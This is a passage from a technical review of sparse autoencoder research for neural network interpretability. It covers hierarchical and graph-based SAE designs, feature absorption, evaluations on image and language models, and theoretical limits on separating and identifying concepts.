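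"Branch" can also mean a parallel path inside the network under study. In most layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, filters of different sizes process the same input side by side. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained an SAE on all the paths of one layer together. Latents for curves were concentrated on the path with 5×5 filters, but many other latents were spread over several paths. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) gives examples from later layers, where latents for animals were weighted towards the 5×5 path and, in one layer, latents for colours were weighted towards the 1×1 path. The separation is only partial, since latents for animal parts had roughly 40% to 60% of their weight on the 5×5 path. An SAE trained on one path alone would miss part of what such latents represent.

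### Learning a graph with several parents

The Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE) from *When Trees Are Not Enough* addresses the tennis-racket problem by letting a latent have no parent, one parent or several. It uses dictionaries of four sizes, and parents can come from any of them. Training alternates between building a graph from the current latents and using the graph to improve them.

The simplest way to build such a graph would be to test every possible parent separately and keep all those that pass. AG-SAE instead scores whole sets of parents, because a link can look convincing alone and be redundant next to the others. A set P has to pass four tests to become the parents of latent c:

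1. All the latents in P are active on most inputs where c is active.
2. Together, the parents' contributions resemble the child's contribution.
3. The resemblance is better, by a fixed margin, than for any smaller set drawn from P or any other candidate set of the same size.
4. Adding c to the parents reduces the reconstruction error.

The measure of resemblance is

S(c, P) = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σₚ zₚdₚ‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²

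Here z is a latent's activation, d is its decoder direction, and E is the average over inputs where c is active. Suppose the latent for tennis rackets contributes t + r + s, where t, r and s are perpendicular vectors of length one that stand for tennis, racket and whatever is specific to tennis rackets. With both parents, only s is unaccounted for, and the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. With tennis alone, r and s are unaccounted for, which gives a lower score of 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

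A latent for red triangles, by contrast, fails the fourth test. It contributes only what "red" and "triangular" already provide, so adding it doesn't reduce the error. The graph omits the link to these parents, but the latent stays in the dictionary. Composition can also cause the first test to miss a relation. If the combined latent replaces "red" and "triangular" on red triangles, the supposed parents are inactive where they should be active.

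The score assumes that a child's direction includes its parents' directions. A latent that contributed only s would therefore score 1 − 3 = −2 and fail. Yet s is what a child adds in H-SAE, where a gate already ties the child to its parent.

Once it has a graph, AG-SAE estimates how much of each parent's direction a child contains and shifts that part back to the parent, which should reduce absorption. It also looks for consistent reconstruction errors on inputs where a child and its parents are all active, and adds latents to correct them. Then it rebuilds the whole graph and repeats these steps until the latents and links have nearly stopped changing.

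In an artificial dataset of 24 features, eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE found the correct parents for all 24, HSAE for ten and Tree SAE for eight. HSAE and Tree SAE cannot represent two parents, so they could not succeed on the eight features with two, but they also identified the parent of only two of the eight features with one. A flat SAE also recovered all 24 feature directions, so recovering the directions is not enough to show how the features are related.

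On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, 65% of the roughly 30,700 active latents had neither parents nor children. Another 5,421 had one parent, and 1,670 had several.

*When Trees Are Not Enough* checks whether sampled links predict activations on new text, whether the child adds something to its parents, and whether a language model rates the links as meaningful without being told which method produced them.

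| Design | One-parent links judged meaningful | Several-parent links judged meaningful | Links that pass all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Flat SAE, graph built afterwards | 69% | 58% | 41% |
| HSAE | 57% | – | 51% |
| Matryoshka SAE, graph built afterwards | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Tree SAE | 23% | – | 19% |

The last column favours AG-SAE because two of the checks resemble the tests it uses to choose parents. The language model's judgements are more independent and show a smaller advantage. A graph built on a flat SAE after training comes fairly close to AG-SAE for links with one parent, so much of the benefit there may come from selecting links carefully rather than from training the latents with the graph. The gap is wider for links with several parents.

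In a separate experiment on the same fixed dictionary, links with several parents predicted new activations in 66% of cases when AG-SAE's method scored whole sets of parents, and in 35% when it chose each parent separately. Training with the graph seems to help most with absorption, where AG-SAE scored 9% and the flat SAE 51%. But HSAE reached 10% without allowing several parents, and Tree SAE reached 5%, though with fewer active latents.

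AG-SAE's latents also had stronger effects on the language model. For each letter of the alphabet, the researchers took the best latent for words that start with that letter. Removing this latent lowered the right letter's score by 3.9 on average, compared with 3.2 for a flat SAE, and adding it also had a larger effect. Random directions and unrelated latents had almost no effect on the letter. This test measures how strongly a latent affects its own concept, but not whether it also affects other concepts.

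The paper's main example is a latent for references to appellants in lawsuits. It has three parents, which respond to appellate language, to forms of the word "appeal", and to the parties in a case. All three were active 442 of the 484 times the child was active. Together they had a resemblance score of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the best pair and 0.25 for the best single parent. A tree allows each latent only one parent, so it would have missed much of this resemblance.

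But the child was also active on 442 of the 448 occasions when all three parents were active together. The parents are therefore almost enough to predict the child, as "red" and "triangular" predict "red triangle". Adding the child reduced the reconstruction error by only 6% of the error with no latents. That was enough to pass the fourth test, but it makes this latent more like "red triangle" than "tennis racket".

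## Do the learned hierarchies match real relations between concepts?

The learned hierarchies match real relations between concepts only partly, at least in images. Most of the designs come from papers that used their own measures and examples, so the results are hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues tested six designs with one protocol on image data. They found that even a flat TopK SAE has latents that form sensible families. But in every design, parent and child latents were often inconsistent in strength, and in H-SAE the children were almost never more specific than their parents.

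### What a good hierarchy requires

Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements. Take a latent for tennis with two children, one for tennis rackets and one for tennis serves:

- Each latent should stand for something a person can recognise.
- A child should be more specific than its parent, as a racket is one aspect of tennis.
- Children of the same parent should resemble one another. Rackets and serves are both part of tennis.
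- If a child is active, its parent should be active too.
- The parent should usually be at least as strong as the child, because evidence for a tennis serve is also evidence for tennis.
- When the parent is active, at least one child often should be, since most pictures of tennis show some particular aspect of it.
- The parent should be stronger on images where its children are stronger.

The requirements about strength are tendencies, not rules. For example, an image can clearly show a racket without showing whether it is for tennis or squash. The data also determine whether the strengths of parent and child should rise together. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, a child's strength is independent of its parent's by default, so even a perfect SAE would show no correlation between them. The benchmark can also scale the child's strength with the parent's, because independent strengths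 may be unrealistic for many natural concepts.

### Scoring a hierarchy without knowing the true one

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in CLIP or Gemma, so the scores rely on activations and on how similar images are. The specificity of latent f is

m(f) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the latent's activation on image i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sim is the cosine similarity between the vectors that represent two images. Pictures of tennis rackets should resemble one another more than pictures of tennis in general, so the racket latent should have a higher m than the tennis latent. A parent-child pair passes if the child's m is higher than the parent's.

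Activation coverage measures whether the child implies the parent. Three more scores describe how a parent p and its children behave together:

dominance = P(aₚ ≥ a_c, given that p and c are both active)

refinement = P(at least one child is active, given that p is active)

correlation = rank correlation between aₚ and the strongest child's activation, over images where at least one child is active

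A rank correlation of 1 means that sorting the images by either activation gives the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

To check the specificity score, Grandien and colleagues applied it to ImageNet's known class hierarchy, using class membership in place of a latent's activation. The narrower class scored higher in 94% of cases, so the score works well on clean categories, although an SAE's latents are often messier. The check doesn't cover the three scores above, because they depend on how strongly a latent activates, and class labels don't vary in strength.

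### Building the graphs

The six designs were a flat TopK SAE, EWG-SAE, MP-SAE, H-SAE and two Matryoshka SAEs, one with nested dictionaries and one with nested sparsity levels. Grandien and colleagues trained each design three times on each of three models: CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. Every SAE had about 6,144 latents, and for the evaluation they kept the 64 strongest activations on each input. For CLIP and DINOv2, which supply one vector per image, they used 500,000 images to build the graphs and another 500,000 to score them. Gemma-4 supplies 280 vectors per image, one for each patch, so they used 50,000 images to build the graphs and 70,000 to score them.

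H-SAE has built-in links between parents and children. For the other designs, the researchers extracted a graph after training, with a method from *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a Matryoshka SAE to explain the decisions of image models. The method makes p a parent of c if the following ratio reaches a threshold:

C(p, c) = (sum of a_c over inputs where p and c are both active) / (sum of a_c over all inputs)

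C is activation coverage weighted by how strongly the child activates. Suppose a child activates at 8 on one image and at 2 on another, and the parent is active only on the first. The ordinary coverage is 0.5, but C is 0.8. The pair would pass the threshold of 0.75 that Wittenmayer and colleagues used, but not the 0.9 that Grandien and colleagues chose.

They then cleaned up each graph by ignoring latents active on fewer than 20 images and dropping families with fewer than five descendants. They also removed latents with more than about 300 children. Most of these latents were noisy and nearly always active, so removing them should eliminate some of the false positives that Cao and colleagues found when relying on activation coverage. If "bird" led to "chicken" and "chicken" to "rooster", they deleted any direct link from "bird" to "rooster".

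### Most hierarchies have two levels

These are the average sizes of the graphs for CLIP:

| Design | Latents in the graph | Top level | Second level | Deeper levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 2,120 | 161 | 1,880 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 139 | 833 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 84 | 926 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 371 | 1,823 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 5,776 | 0 |

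MP-SAE is missing because its graph was empty. The graphs for DINOv2 were smaller (the TopK SAE's had 833 latents, for example), but the differences between designs were similar on all three models.

About a third of the TopK SAE's latents appeared in its graph, although its training doesn't encourage a hierarchy. The children were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar to each other. However, an active parent seldom had an active child. EWG-SAE did no better, and often did slightly worse.

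Nested dictionaries made activations more consistent, but the latents in the graph were too general. Their average specificity was 0.46, about the same as for random images, compared with 0.62 for the TopK SAE. Feature hedging might have contributed, since the smallest nested dictionary had only 96 latents and may have mixed several concepts into each.

Nested sparsity levels produced the deepest graphs. One top-level latent for birds has a child for chickens, which has children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird latent also has a child for angels, probably because they have wings. The depth of these graphs is surprising because the same kind of loss favours absorption in the earlier corgi example. That example included a level with only one active latent. Here the sparsest level allowed 64 active latents and the densest allowed all 6,144, so merging two latents into one would reduce the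 loss less.

Some of the extra depth may come from redundancy. About 1,700 of this SAE's latents had a sibling such that both were active in more than half of the cases where either was. These pairs could be near copies. The children of top-level latents were clearly more specific than their parents, but specificity hardly changed further down the graph.

### Soft absorption

The threshold of 0.9 keeps most ordinary absorption out of the extracted graphs, because a latent that is inactive on another latent's images doesn't qualify as its parent. But Grandien and colleagues found a continuous form, which they call soft absorption. The parent and child latents are both active, but the more strongly the child activates, the more weakly the parent does.

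Suppose p is the direction for tennis and c, at right angles to it, is the direction for whatever distinguishes a racket. An image has activation 5p + sc, where s is larger when the racket is more prominent. If the dictionary contains p and c, the tennis latent has activation 5 on all such images. Now suppose that the racket latent has taken over some of the tennis direction, so that it points along 0.6p + 0.8c. To reconstruct the image exactly, the racket latent needs activation 1.25s, which leaves 5 − 0.75s for the tennis latent:

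| s | Racket latent | Tennis latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

All three images contain the same amount of tennis, and the activation coverage is perfect, but the rank correlation is −1. The tennis latent is therefore a badly misleading measure of how much tennis an image contains.

A penalty on the sum of activations encourages this arrangement, because at s = 4 the sum is 7, compared with 9 for the dictionary of p and c. A TopK SAE lacks this penalty, but it can use one fewer latent on images where the combined direction fits well, and use the tennis latent as a correction on the others. Karvonen and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the first-letter test, where a parent latent was often weakly active and several other latents together supplied the rest.

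All the designs with a graph on CLIP showed soft absorption. In each, the average correlation between parents and children was positive, but many families had a negative correlation. The TopK SAE scored poorly on both dominance and correlation. H-SAE's gate ensures that the parent is active whenever the child is, but doesn't control how strongly either one activates, and the two strengths were poorly correlated. Matryoshka SAEs did better overall, especially with nested sparsity levels, but didn't solve the problem.

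A low score isn't always a sign of absorption, since a model could reasonably represent "egg" more strongly than "chicken" on a picture of an egg. Still, Grandien and colleagues suspect that tight limits on the number of active latents contribute to the low scores, and suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

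### Why did H-SAE look better on text?

In the image experiments, H-SAE's parents were fairly coherent, but its children often were not. One parent responded to landscapes and pollution, and another to kitchens and living rooms. The images that most activated some of their children had nothing obvious in common. A latent with such varied images gets a low specificity score, so the result reflects incoherent children more than a reversed hierarchy.

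Muchane and colleagues saw much clearer hierarchies in text, but they relied on selected examples, so good families could exist alongside many poor ones.

The two studies also differed in scale. Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs using up to 16,000 parents and a billion activation vectors, whereas Grandien and colleagues used 361 parents and, for CLIP and DINOv2, at most a few million images. Both allowed 32 active parents per input, so each parent is active on an average of 9% of inputs when there are 361 parents, compared with 0.2% when there are 16,000. A parent that is active on 9% of images is unlikely to represent anything as narrow as marriage or airports. The H-SAE also selects one of the parent's 16 sublatents whenever the parent is active, even if none fits.

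Text may also be easier because each activation vector belongs to a single token, while CLIP's vector covers a whole image that may contain many things. This can't be the full explanation, since the results were similar on Gemma-4's image patches. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to H-SAE, because its scores cover all of its latents, while the other designs' scores cover only the latents kept after extraction and clean-up.

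### How far can we trust the scores?

The specificity and sibling scores measure similarity with the same model that supplied the activations. For example, one extracted family has a parent for "pool" and children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so it represents swimming pools and pool tables as similar, and a score based on CLIP's vectors will tend to rate the family highly. Such scores are reasonable for studying how CLIP organises concepts, but not for testing whether the hierarchy matches real relations between them.

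Wittenmayer and colleagues found some evidence that learned hierarchies match real relations by asking people to rate pairs of latents from a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, trained on CLIP's image patches. The raters saw 990 linked pairs, along with 110 random pairs as a control, and rated most of the linked pairs as mostly or fully related.

Related concepts need not be parent and child, so they also asked GPT-5.5 to judge the direction of 1,000 links from example images. It considered both latents coherent in 727 pairs and found a clear parent-child relation in 376 of those. The direction was right in 300 of the 376, which they report as 80% accuracy. But the judge confirmed only 30% of the 1,000 links. Some of the others may be real relations that five images per latent are too few to show.

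Grandien and colleagues also varied the extraction method by changing the threshold, skipping clean-up steps and linking latents by the similarity of their activation strengths. These changes affected the size and quality of the graphs, but the differences between designs stayed broadly the same, so the extraction method doesn't seem to explain them.

A graph built from joint activations can't include relations that absorption has hidden. If "short" activates its own latent instead of the one for "starts with S", the two latents are seldom active together, so the method leaves out the link. A small graph could therefore mean that the model has few hierarchical concepts, or that the SAE has absorbed many of them.

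### Should training enforce the hierarchy?

Researchers can build a hierarchy into an SAE's training or extract a graph from the SAE after training. The main argument for extraction is that the graph can fit whatever the SAE has learned. A latent can have any number of children and parents, whereas H-SAE gives every parent the same number of sublatents. Wittenmayer and colleagues add that a taxonomy imposed from outside may not match the one the model uses. The comparison on Gemma-2-2B in *When Trees Are Not Enough* supports extraction for text as well, since the links extracted from a flat SAE made sense more often than those HSAE and Tree SAE learned in training.

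An extracted hierarchy can wrongly place one concept under another just because the two often occur together. Cows often stand in fields, so a graph based on whole images might make "field" a parent of "cow". Wittenmayer and colleagues compare activations within image patches partly to avoid this.

In text, *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examined 916 links in which one latent was active mostly in contexts where another was active. It classified 99.6% of them as predictive, meaning that one latent helps predict where the other is active, and the rest as taxonomic. The test for a taxonomic link is crude because it requires the two latents to share at least four of their eight top tokens, and latents for dogs and corgis could easily fail it. But the paper also looked more closely at one parent latent, which responds to words such as "although" and "despite", and found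 only three descendants that were genuine specialisations.

Enforcing the hierarchy makes the most sense when someone already knows which categories they need. In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a stack of three SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for each level of a small taxonomy. The animal taxonomy had 18 concepts such as "cow" at the bottom, six such as "mammal" above them, and two at the top. Each concept has a reserved latent. The first SAE takes the language model's activations as input, and each later one takes the previous SAE's reconstruction.

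The training data contain labels only for the bottom level. The method gets a label for the next level by adding the probabilities that the SAE below assigns to each category's members. If cow has 0.7, bat 0.1 and honeybee 0.2, then mammal has 0.8 and insect 0.2, so the SAE above learns to activate "mammal".

Guo and colleagues compared TaxoSAE with a flat SAE that also had labels for the upper levels. The flat SAE identified the categories equally well, but its levels didn't stay consistent with one another. When the researchers edited a latent to replace one concept with another, the model gave the intended new answer in 84.7% of cases with TaxoSAE and 5.5% with the flat SAE. TaxoSAE also categorized some concepts that weren't in its training data. For example, questions about beetles activated the insect latent, although the training data included honeybees but not beetles.

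These results come from favourable conditions. Before training the SAEs, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on all the facts and category links, so the model had recently learned the same taxonomy they then imposed. The taxonomy also had only 18 concepts at its lowest level, so the results provide little evidence about the thousands of concepts in an ordinary SAE, most of which nobody has labelled.

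The meaningless child features that H-SAE learned on images illustrate the risk of enforcing a structure without such labels. Grandien and colleagues suggest a mixture, in which the designer fixes a few general categories and lets the lower levels emerge from the data.

AG-SAE, the graph-based design in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, combines the two approaches by alternating between extracting a graph and using it in training. One experiment isolated part of this cycle by extracting a single graph from a finished SAE and using it once to shift the parents' share of each child's direction back to the parents. This lowered absorption from 42% to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Over five rounds of the full cycle, the number of latents with at least one parent rose from 3,125 to 7,091. The training loss rewards the kind of links that the extraction detects, so some increase is unsurprising.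 The drop in absorption is stronger evidence that an extracted graph can improve the latents.

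## Can a few latents separate an attribute in principle?

A few latents together can often separate an attribute that no single latent separates. Whether they can depends on where the attribute's inputs lie among the others, and for some arrangements, no number of ReLU latents is enough. Even when suitable latents exist, training may not find them. Unlabelled data alone don't determine the underlying attributes, so any method needs further assumptions, such as sparsity or inputs that come in related pairs.

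### Concepts as sets of inputs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats a concept as a set of inputs rather than a direction. This matches how researchers usually interpret a latent, by looking at the inputs that activate it. "Red" is then the set of activation vectors that come from red things. A latent, which the paper calls a neuron, also defines a set, the region of activation space where it is active. A ReLU latent computes w·x + b and is active where the result is positive. Its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which in two dimensions is a straight line.

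A group of latents represents the inputs on which all of them are active, so a latent that responds to several things can still be useful. If one latent is active on apples and cherries and another on apples and pears, the two together pick out apples.

The paper distinguishes three standards for how well a group represents a concept:

- Detection requires every input with the concept to activate the whole group. False alarms don't matter, so a latent that is always active detects everything.
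- Separation also requires every other input in the data to leave at least one latent in the group inactive.
- Approximation compares the group's region with the concept across the whole space, including parts where there are no data. The error is the total probability of the points on which the two disagree, under a distribution that the researcher chooses.

A group of latents can separate a concept perfectly and still approximate it badly if its region also covers a large empty area. This matters when new inputs fall into that area.

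### What flat boundaries can separate

Let C be the concept and D all the other inputs. The convex hull of a set, conv, is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains it. For points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. One ReLU latent can separate the concept exactly when

conv(C) ∩ conv(D) = ∅

which means that the two hulls don't overlap, so that a flat boundary fits between them. A finite group of latents can separate it exactly when

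conv(C) ∩ D = ∅

so that no other input lies inside the concept's hull. (Strictly, D and its hull include their edges here, so the other inputs can't come arbitrarily close to the hull either.)

The second condition is necessary because if two points are on the active side of a flat boundary, so is the straight line between them. A group that is active on the whole concept is therefore active on the concept's whole hull. The condition is also sufficient, because for any input outside the hull there is a boundary that separates it from the hull, and the proof shows that a finite number of boundaries can exclude all such inputs.

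Suppose redness and triangularity are the two axes of a plane, and objects lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). One latent can separate the red objects (x > 0.5), another the triangles (y > 0.5), and another the red triangles (x + y > 1.5), so overlap alone doesn't prevent separation. The concept "red or triangular, but not both" needs two latents. One isn't enough because the concept's hull, the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), crosses the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But neither (0, 0) nor (1, 1) lies in the hull, so one latent can exclude (0, 0) by being active where x + y > 0.5, and the other can exclude (1, 1) by being active where x + y < 1.5.

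Nested concepts can be harder to separate. For example, the corgis might fill a disc of radius 1, with other breeds in a ring all the way around it. One or two boundaries can't separate them, because the region containing the corgis extends outward without limit and so includes part of the ring. Three boundaries can enclose the corgis in a triangle. The tightest triangle around the disc has corners at a distance of 2 from the centre, so three latents are enough if the ring starts further out than that. If the ring starts at 1.5, four latents are needed, and if it starts at 1.1, eight are needed.

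Suppose the concept is the ring itself, "dogs other than corgis". Its hull contains the corgis in the middle, so no number of ReLU latents can separate it. One could also require the corgi latent to be inactive, but the paper defines its groups only by active latents. In the earlier example with directions p and c, a single latent with encoder weights p − c could separate these dogs because the corgis lay to one side of them.

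If one boundary can separate any two concepts, ten concepts need at most nine latents each, or 90 in total, and fewer if groups share latents.

Approximation can take many more latents. For a smooth, rounded concept in r dimensions, the paper proves that some group of m latents has an error of at most a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). Doubling the number of latents lowers this bound by 75% in two dimensions, but by only 8% in 17 dimensions.

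### How many concepts can the groups represent?

If every concept has its own group of at most k latents from a dictionary of d, the number of concepts can't exceed the number of such groups:

number of concepts ≤ C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k)

Here C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j latents from d. With 100 latents and at most two per concept, the total is 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. With at most three, it is 166,750. This is why separate latents for colours and shapes can cover every combination of the two.

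The limit counts every possible assignment, including useless ones. If two latents are never active together, their overlap is empty, so the pair can't represent anything. In a sparse SAE, that may be true of most pairs.

A TopK SAE makes this worse because the chosen latents must all be among the k strongest on the same input. A group of more than k latents is never fully active, however large the dictionary is. Even a smaller group is not fully active on inputs where stronger latents push one of its members out of the top k.

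But competition between latents can also help. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, three latents compute 1, x + 2 and 2 − x, and the SAE keeps the two largest. The first latent is active at x = −2 and x = 2, but not at x = 0, where the other two both equal 2. This single TopK latent separates two points from a third between them, which no group of ReLU latents can do, so the two separation theorems don't limit TopK SAEs.

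*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that each SAE design makes assumptions about how the network arranges its concepts. ReLU latents suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, while TopK latents suit concepts that differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. If the concepts are arranged differently, the SAE can miss some of them.

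### How close do trained SAEs come?

The theorems assume that someone can choose the encoder weights freely. To see what training produces, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports experiments on three kinds of data:

- The artificial data are eight clusters of points in a plane.
- Imagenette consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, which the image model DINOv3 turns into vectors of 768 numbers.
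- The Yelp data are sentences from reviews, each labelled with the star rating of the whole review.

For each concept, the researchers ranked the latents by their individual F1 scores, then computed the F1 score for the overlap of the top one, two, three and so on.

| Concept | SAE | F1 of one latent | F1 of the best group | Latents in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
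| Cluster surrounded by others | TopK | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Tench (a fish), Imagenette | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| One-star sentences, Yelp | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

For a cluster at the edge of the artificial data, one latent could reach a perfect score, as the theory predicts. The artificial results come from the best of ten training runs, which is reasonable for showing what is possible, but a typical run does worse. The labels may partly explain the low Yelp scores, since a one-star review can contain neutral sentences.

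Larger groups don't always help. Each added latent removes false alarms, but it also removes inputs that do contain the concept, and in very sparse SAEs adding a second latent often lowered the score. ReLU SAEs did best with a group for 13 of the 15 Imagenette and Yelp classes. With TopK SAEs included, however, a single TopK latent had the best score for 12 of the 15. Groups seem partly to compensate for the limits of a single ReLU latent.

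Flat boundaries can separate the Imagenette classes almost perfectly, but the SAEs didn't learn them. A linear classifier, which uses the same kind of boundary as a single ReLU latent, reached an F1 of 0.998. The best combinations of SAE latents reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU. The comparison favours the classifier, which had the labels and was scored on the data it was fitted to, but it still shows that geometry was not the main obstacle. On a second artificial dataset, with 12 partly overlapping clusters, hand-constructed boundaries had an error of 0.014, against 0.024 for the best trained ReLU SAE.

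A group of latents can partly detect an attribute that has no latent of its own. When the training data included the tench class, a single TopK latent identified it with an F1 of 0.98. Without tench in the training data, the best group of latents learned from the other nine classes still reached 0.80.

The paper also tested a pair of overlapping attributes in Gemma-2-2B: which letter a token starts with and whether a space comes before it. In four of five SAEs, the overlap of a letter latent and a space latent matched the combination with an average F1 of 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.31 to 0.47 for the best single latent. In the fifth SAE, which had 640 active latents per token, both scores were about 0.2. Even the higher scores are far from a clean separation, partly because the letter latents are imprecise. Across 36 SAEs, the narrowest latent that was active on most tokens starting with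 a given letter matched that letter well only 5% of the time. It usually covered other tokens too, especially ones with that letter second.

### Unlabelled data don't determine the attributes

All these scores use labels to decide which latents to combine, but an SAE trains without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can be guaranteed to find the true attributes from unlabelled data alone (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*).

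Suppose that two independent, normally distributed numbers u and v determine every image, with u for colour and v for size. Now define

a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2

These are also independent and normally distributed. A process that starts from a and b, works out u and v, and then draws the image produces the same collection of images, so no one can tell from the images whether u and v or a and b are the "real" attributes. But the two descriptions are completely entangled, because changing colour alone changes both a and b. According to the theorem, any set of two or more independent attributes with a continuous distribution, normal or not, has infinitely many such alternatives.

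Disentanglement can still be possible in practice, but success depends on assumptions about both the method and the data, and these have to fit each other. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Those models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and, unlike SAEs, don't rely on sparsity.

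### What sparsity adds

Sparsity can distinguish u and v from their mixtures. Suppose each of two attributes is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the other. An input has 0.2 non-zero numbers on average when described by the true attributes, but 0.38 when described by a and b, because an input with only one attribute then needs both numbers. A method that looks for the sparsest description will therefore choose the true attributes.

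The guarantees for SAEs are narrower than this example suggests. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution when features are so sparse that nearly every input contains only one, and no two feature directions point partly the same way. Nested concepts can't meet the one-feature condition, because every corgi has at least two features, dog and corgi. A red triangle also has at least two, red and triangle. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input, up to a fixed number. Under this and further conditions, the data determine the features even if there are more features than dimensions and their number is unknown.

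In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) require only that two training runs on the same data find nearly the same dictionary and activations, not that an SAE find the true concepts. They prove that this happens if reconstruction is accurate enough, latents that are active together have sufficiently distinct directions, and the combinations of active latents vary enough.

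Hierarchies can violate the last condition, which requires that, for every latent, two inputs can share that latent and no other. If a corgi latent is active only when a dog latent is, any two corgis share both, and the condition fails. An SAE with full absorption meets the condition, since its dog latent is inactive on corgis. So the theorem covers the absorbed dictionary more easily than the one we want. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct, because both runs could absorb the same parent.

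### What paired inputs add

Another kind of assumption is about how the data are collected. Between two neighbouring frames of a video of a robot arm, perhaps only one joint and the lighting change. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can be enough to recover the attributes. The method requires knowing how many attributes changed in each pair, but not which ones. The attributes must be independent and continuous, and the set of unchanged attributes must vary enough from pair to pair that each attribute is sometimes the only one two such sets share.

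Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. Their example compares a pretty pink round matte frame with an ugly grey round metallic one. Each description involves five concepts, but only three differ. If the model represents concepts as linear directions, subtracting one activation vector from the other cancels everything the two texts share:

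x₂ − x₁ = A(c₂ − c₁)

Here c₁ and c₂ list the strengths of the concepts in the two texts, and the columns of A are the concepts' directions. A sparse shift autoencoder takes this difference as its input and learns to reconstruct it while keeping the average number of active latents below a limit.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the latents recover each concept separately, apart from its order and scale, when the limit is set to the true average number of changes. Without the limit, the latents recover the changes only up to an arbitrary linear mixture. To see why, suppose one latent responds to changes in colour plus changes in texture, and another to changes in texture alone. A pair that differs only in colour activates one latent, but a pair that differs only in texture activates both. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, an average of 1.5 mixed latents are active per pair, which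 exceeds the limit of 1 that separate latents would meet.

The proof also requires the concepts that change to have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than the activations have dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, the limit is 2,304 concepts, far fewer than the number of latents in a typical SAE. The concepts' strengths must also vary continuously. Finally, for every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change all the others, because two concepts that always change together can't be told apart.

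Nested concepts can meet this last condition, although they violate the one in Nelson and colleagues' theorem. Going from a poodle to a corgi changes "corgi" but not "dog", and going from a cat to a poodle changes "dog" but not "corgi". In some pairs of inputs, the child concept therefore varies on its own, which can't happen with single inputs.

When all the conditions hold, adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations changes exactly one concept, so the method is guaranteed to disentangle concepts in the stronger sense. In practice, Joshi and colleagues replace the count of active latents with the sum of their absolute activations, and they don't know the true number of concepts. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well the method works.

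### Why training can miss a solution that exists

Training can stop at a different solution even when the best one is correct, as in Plascencia's failure to recover known features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. Each input contains one of two features, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Suppose the first latent has activation 1 on both features and decoder direction (½, ½), while the second has encoder weights of zero and is never active. The SAE then reconstructs every input as (½, ½), with a squared error of 0.5. Giving each feature its own latent would reduce the error to zero.

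Yet gradient training gets stuck here. Small changes to the first latent's encoder weights alone, or to its decoder direction alone, can't lower the error, and the second latent gets no gradient because it is never active. Tang and colleagues use this to explain why restarting dead latents helps, and they argue that nested concepts similarly trap training in solutions where absorption persists. Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to known directions, which again uses outside information.

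The encoder adds another limit. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a one-pass encoder can't always compute the best sparse code, even when that code is recoverable in theory. Nelson and colleagues tried an encoder that refines its code in five steps. On artificial data with randomly chosen directions, it made training almost perfectly repeatable. After they matched the latents of two runs, 99.7% of the latents active in either run were active in both, compared with 49% for the one-step encoder.

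On a real language model, Pythia-160m, the same change reduced the agreement from 53% to 38%, although reconstruction improved. An ordinary TopK SAE reached 40%. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining barrier for their multi-step design is optimisation rather than the encoder's expressive power.

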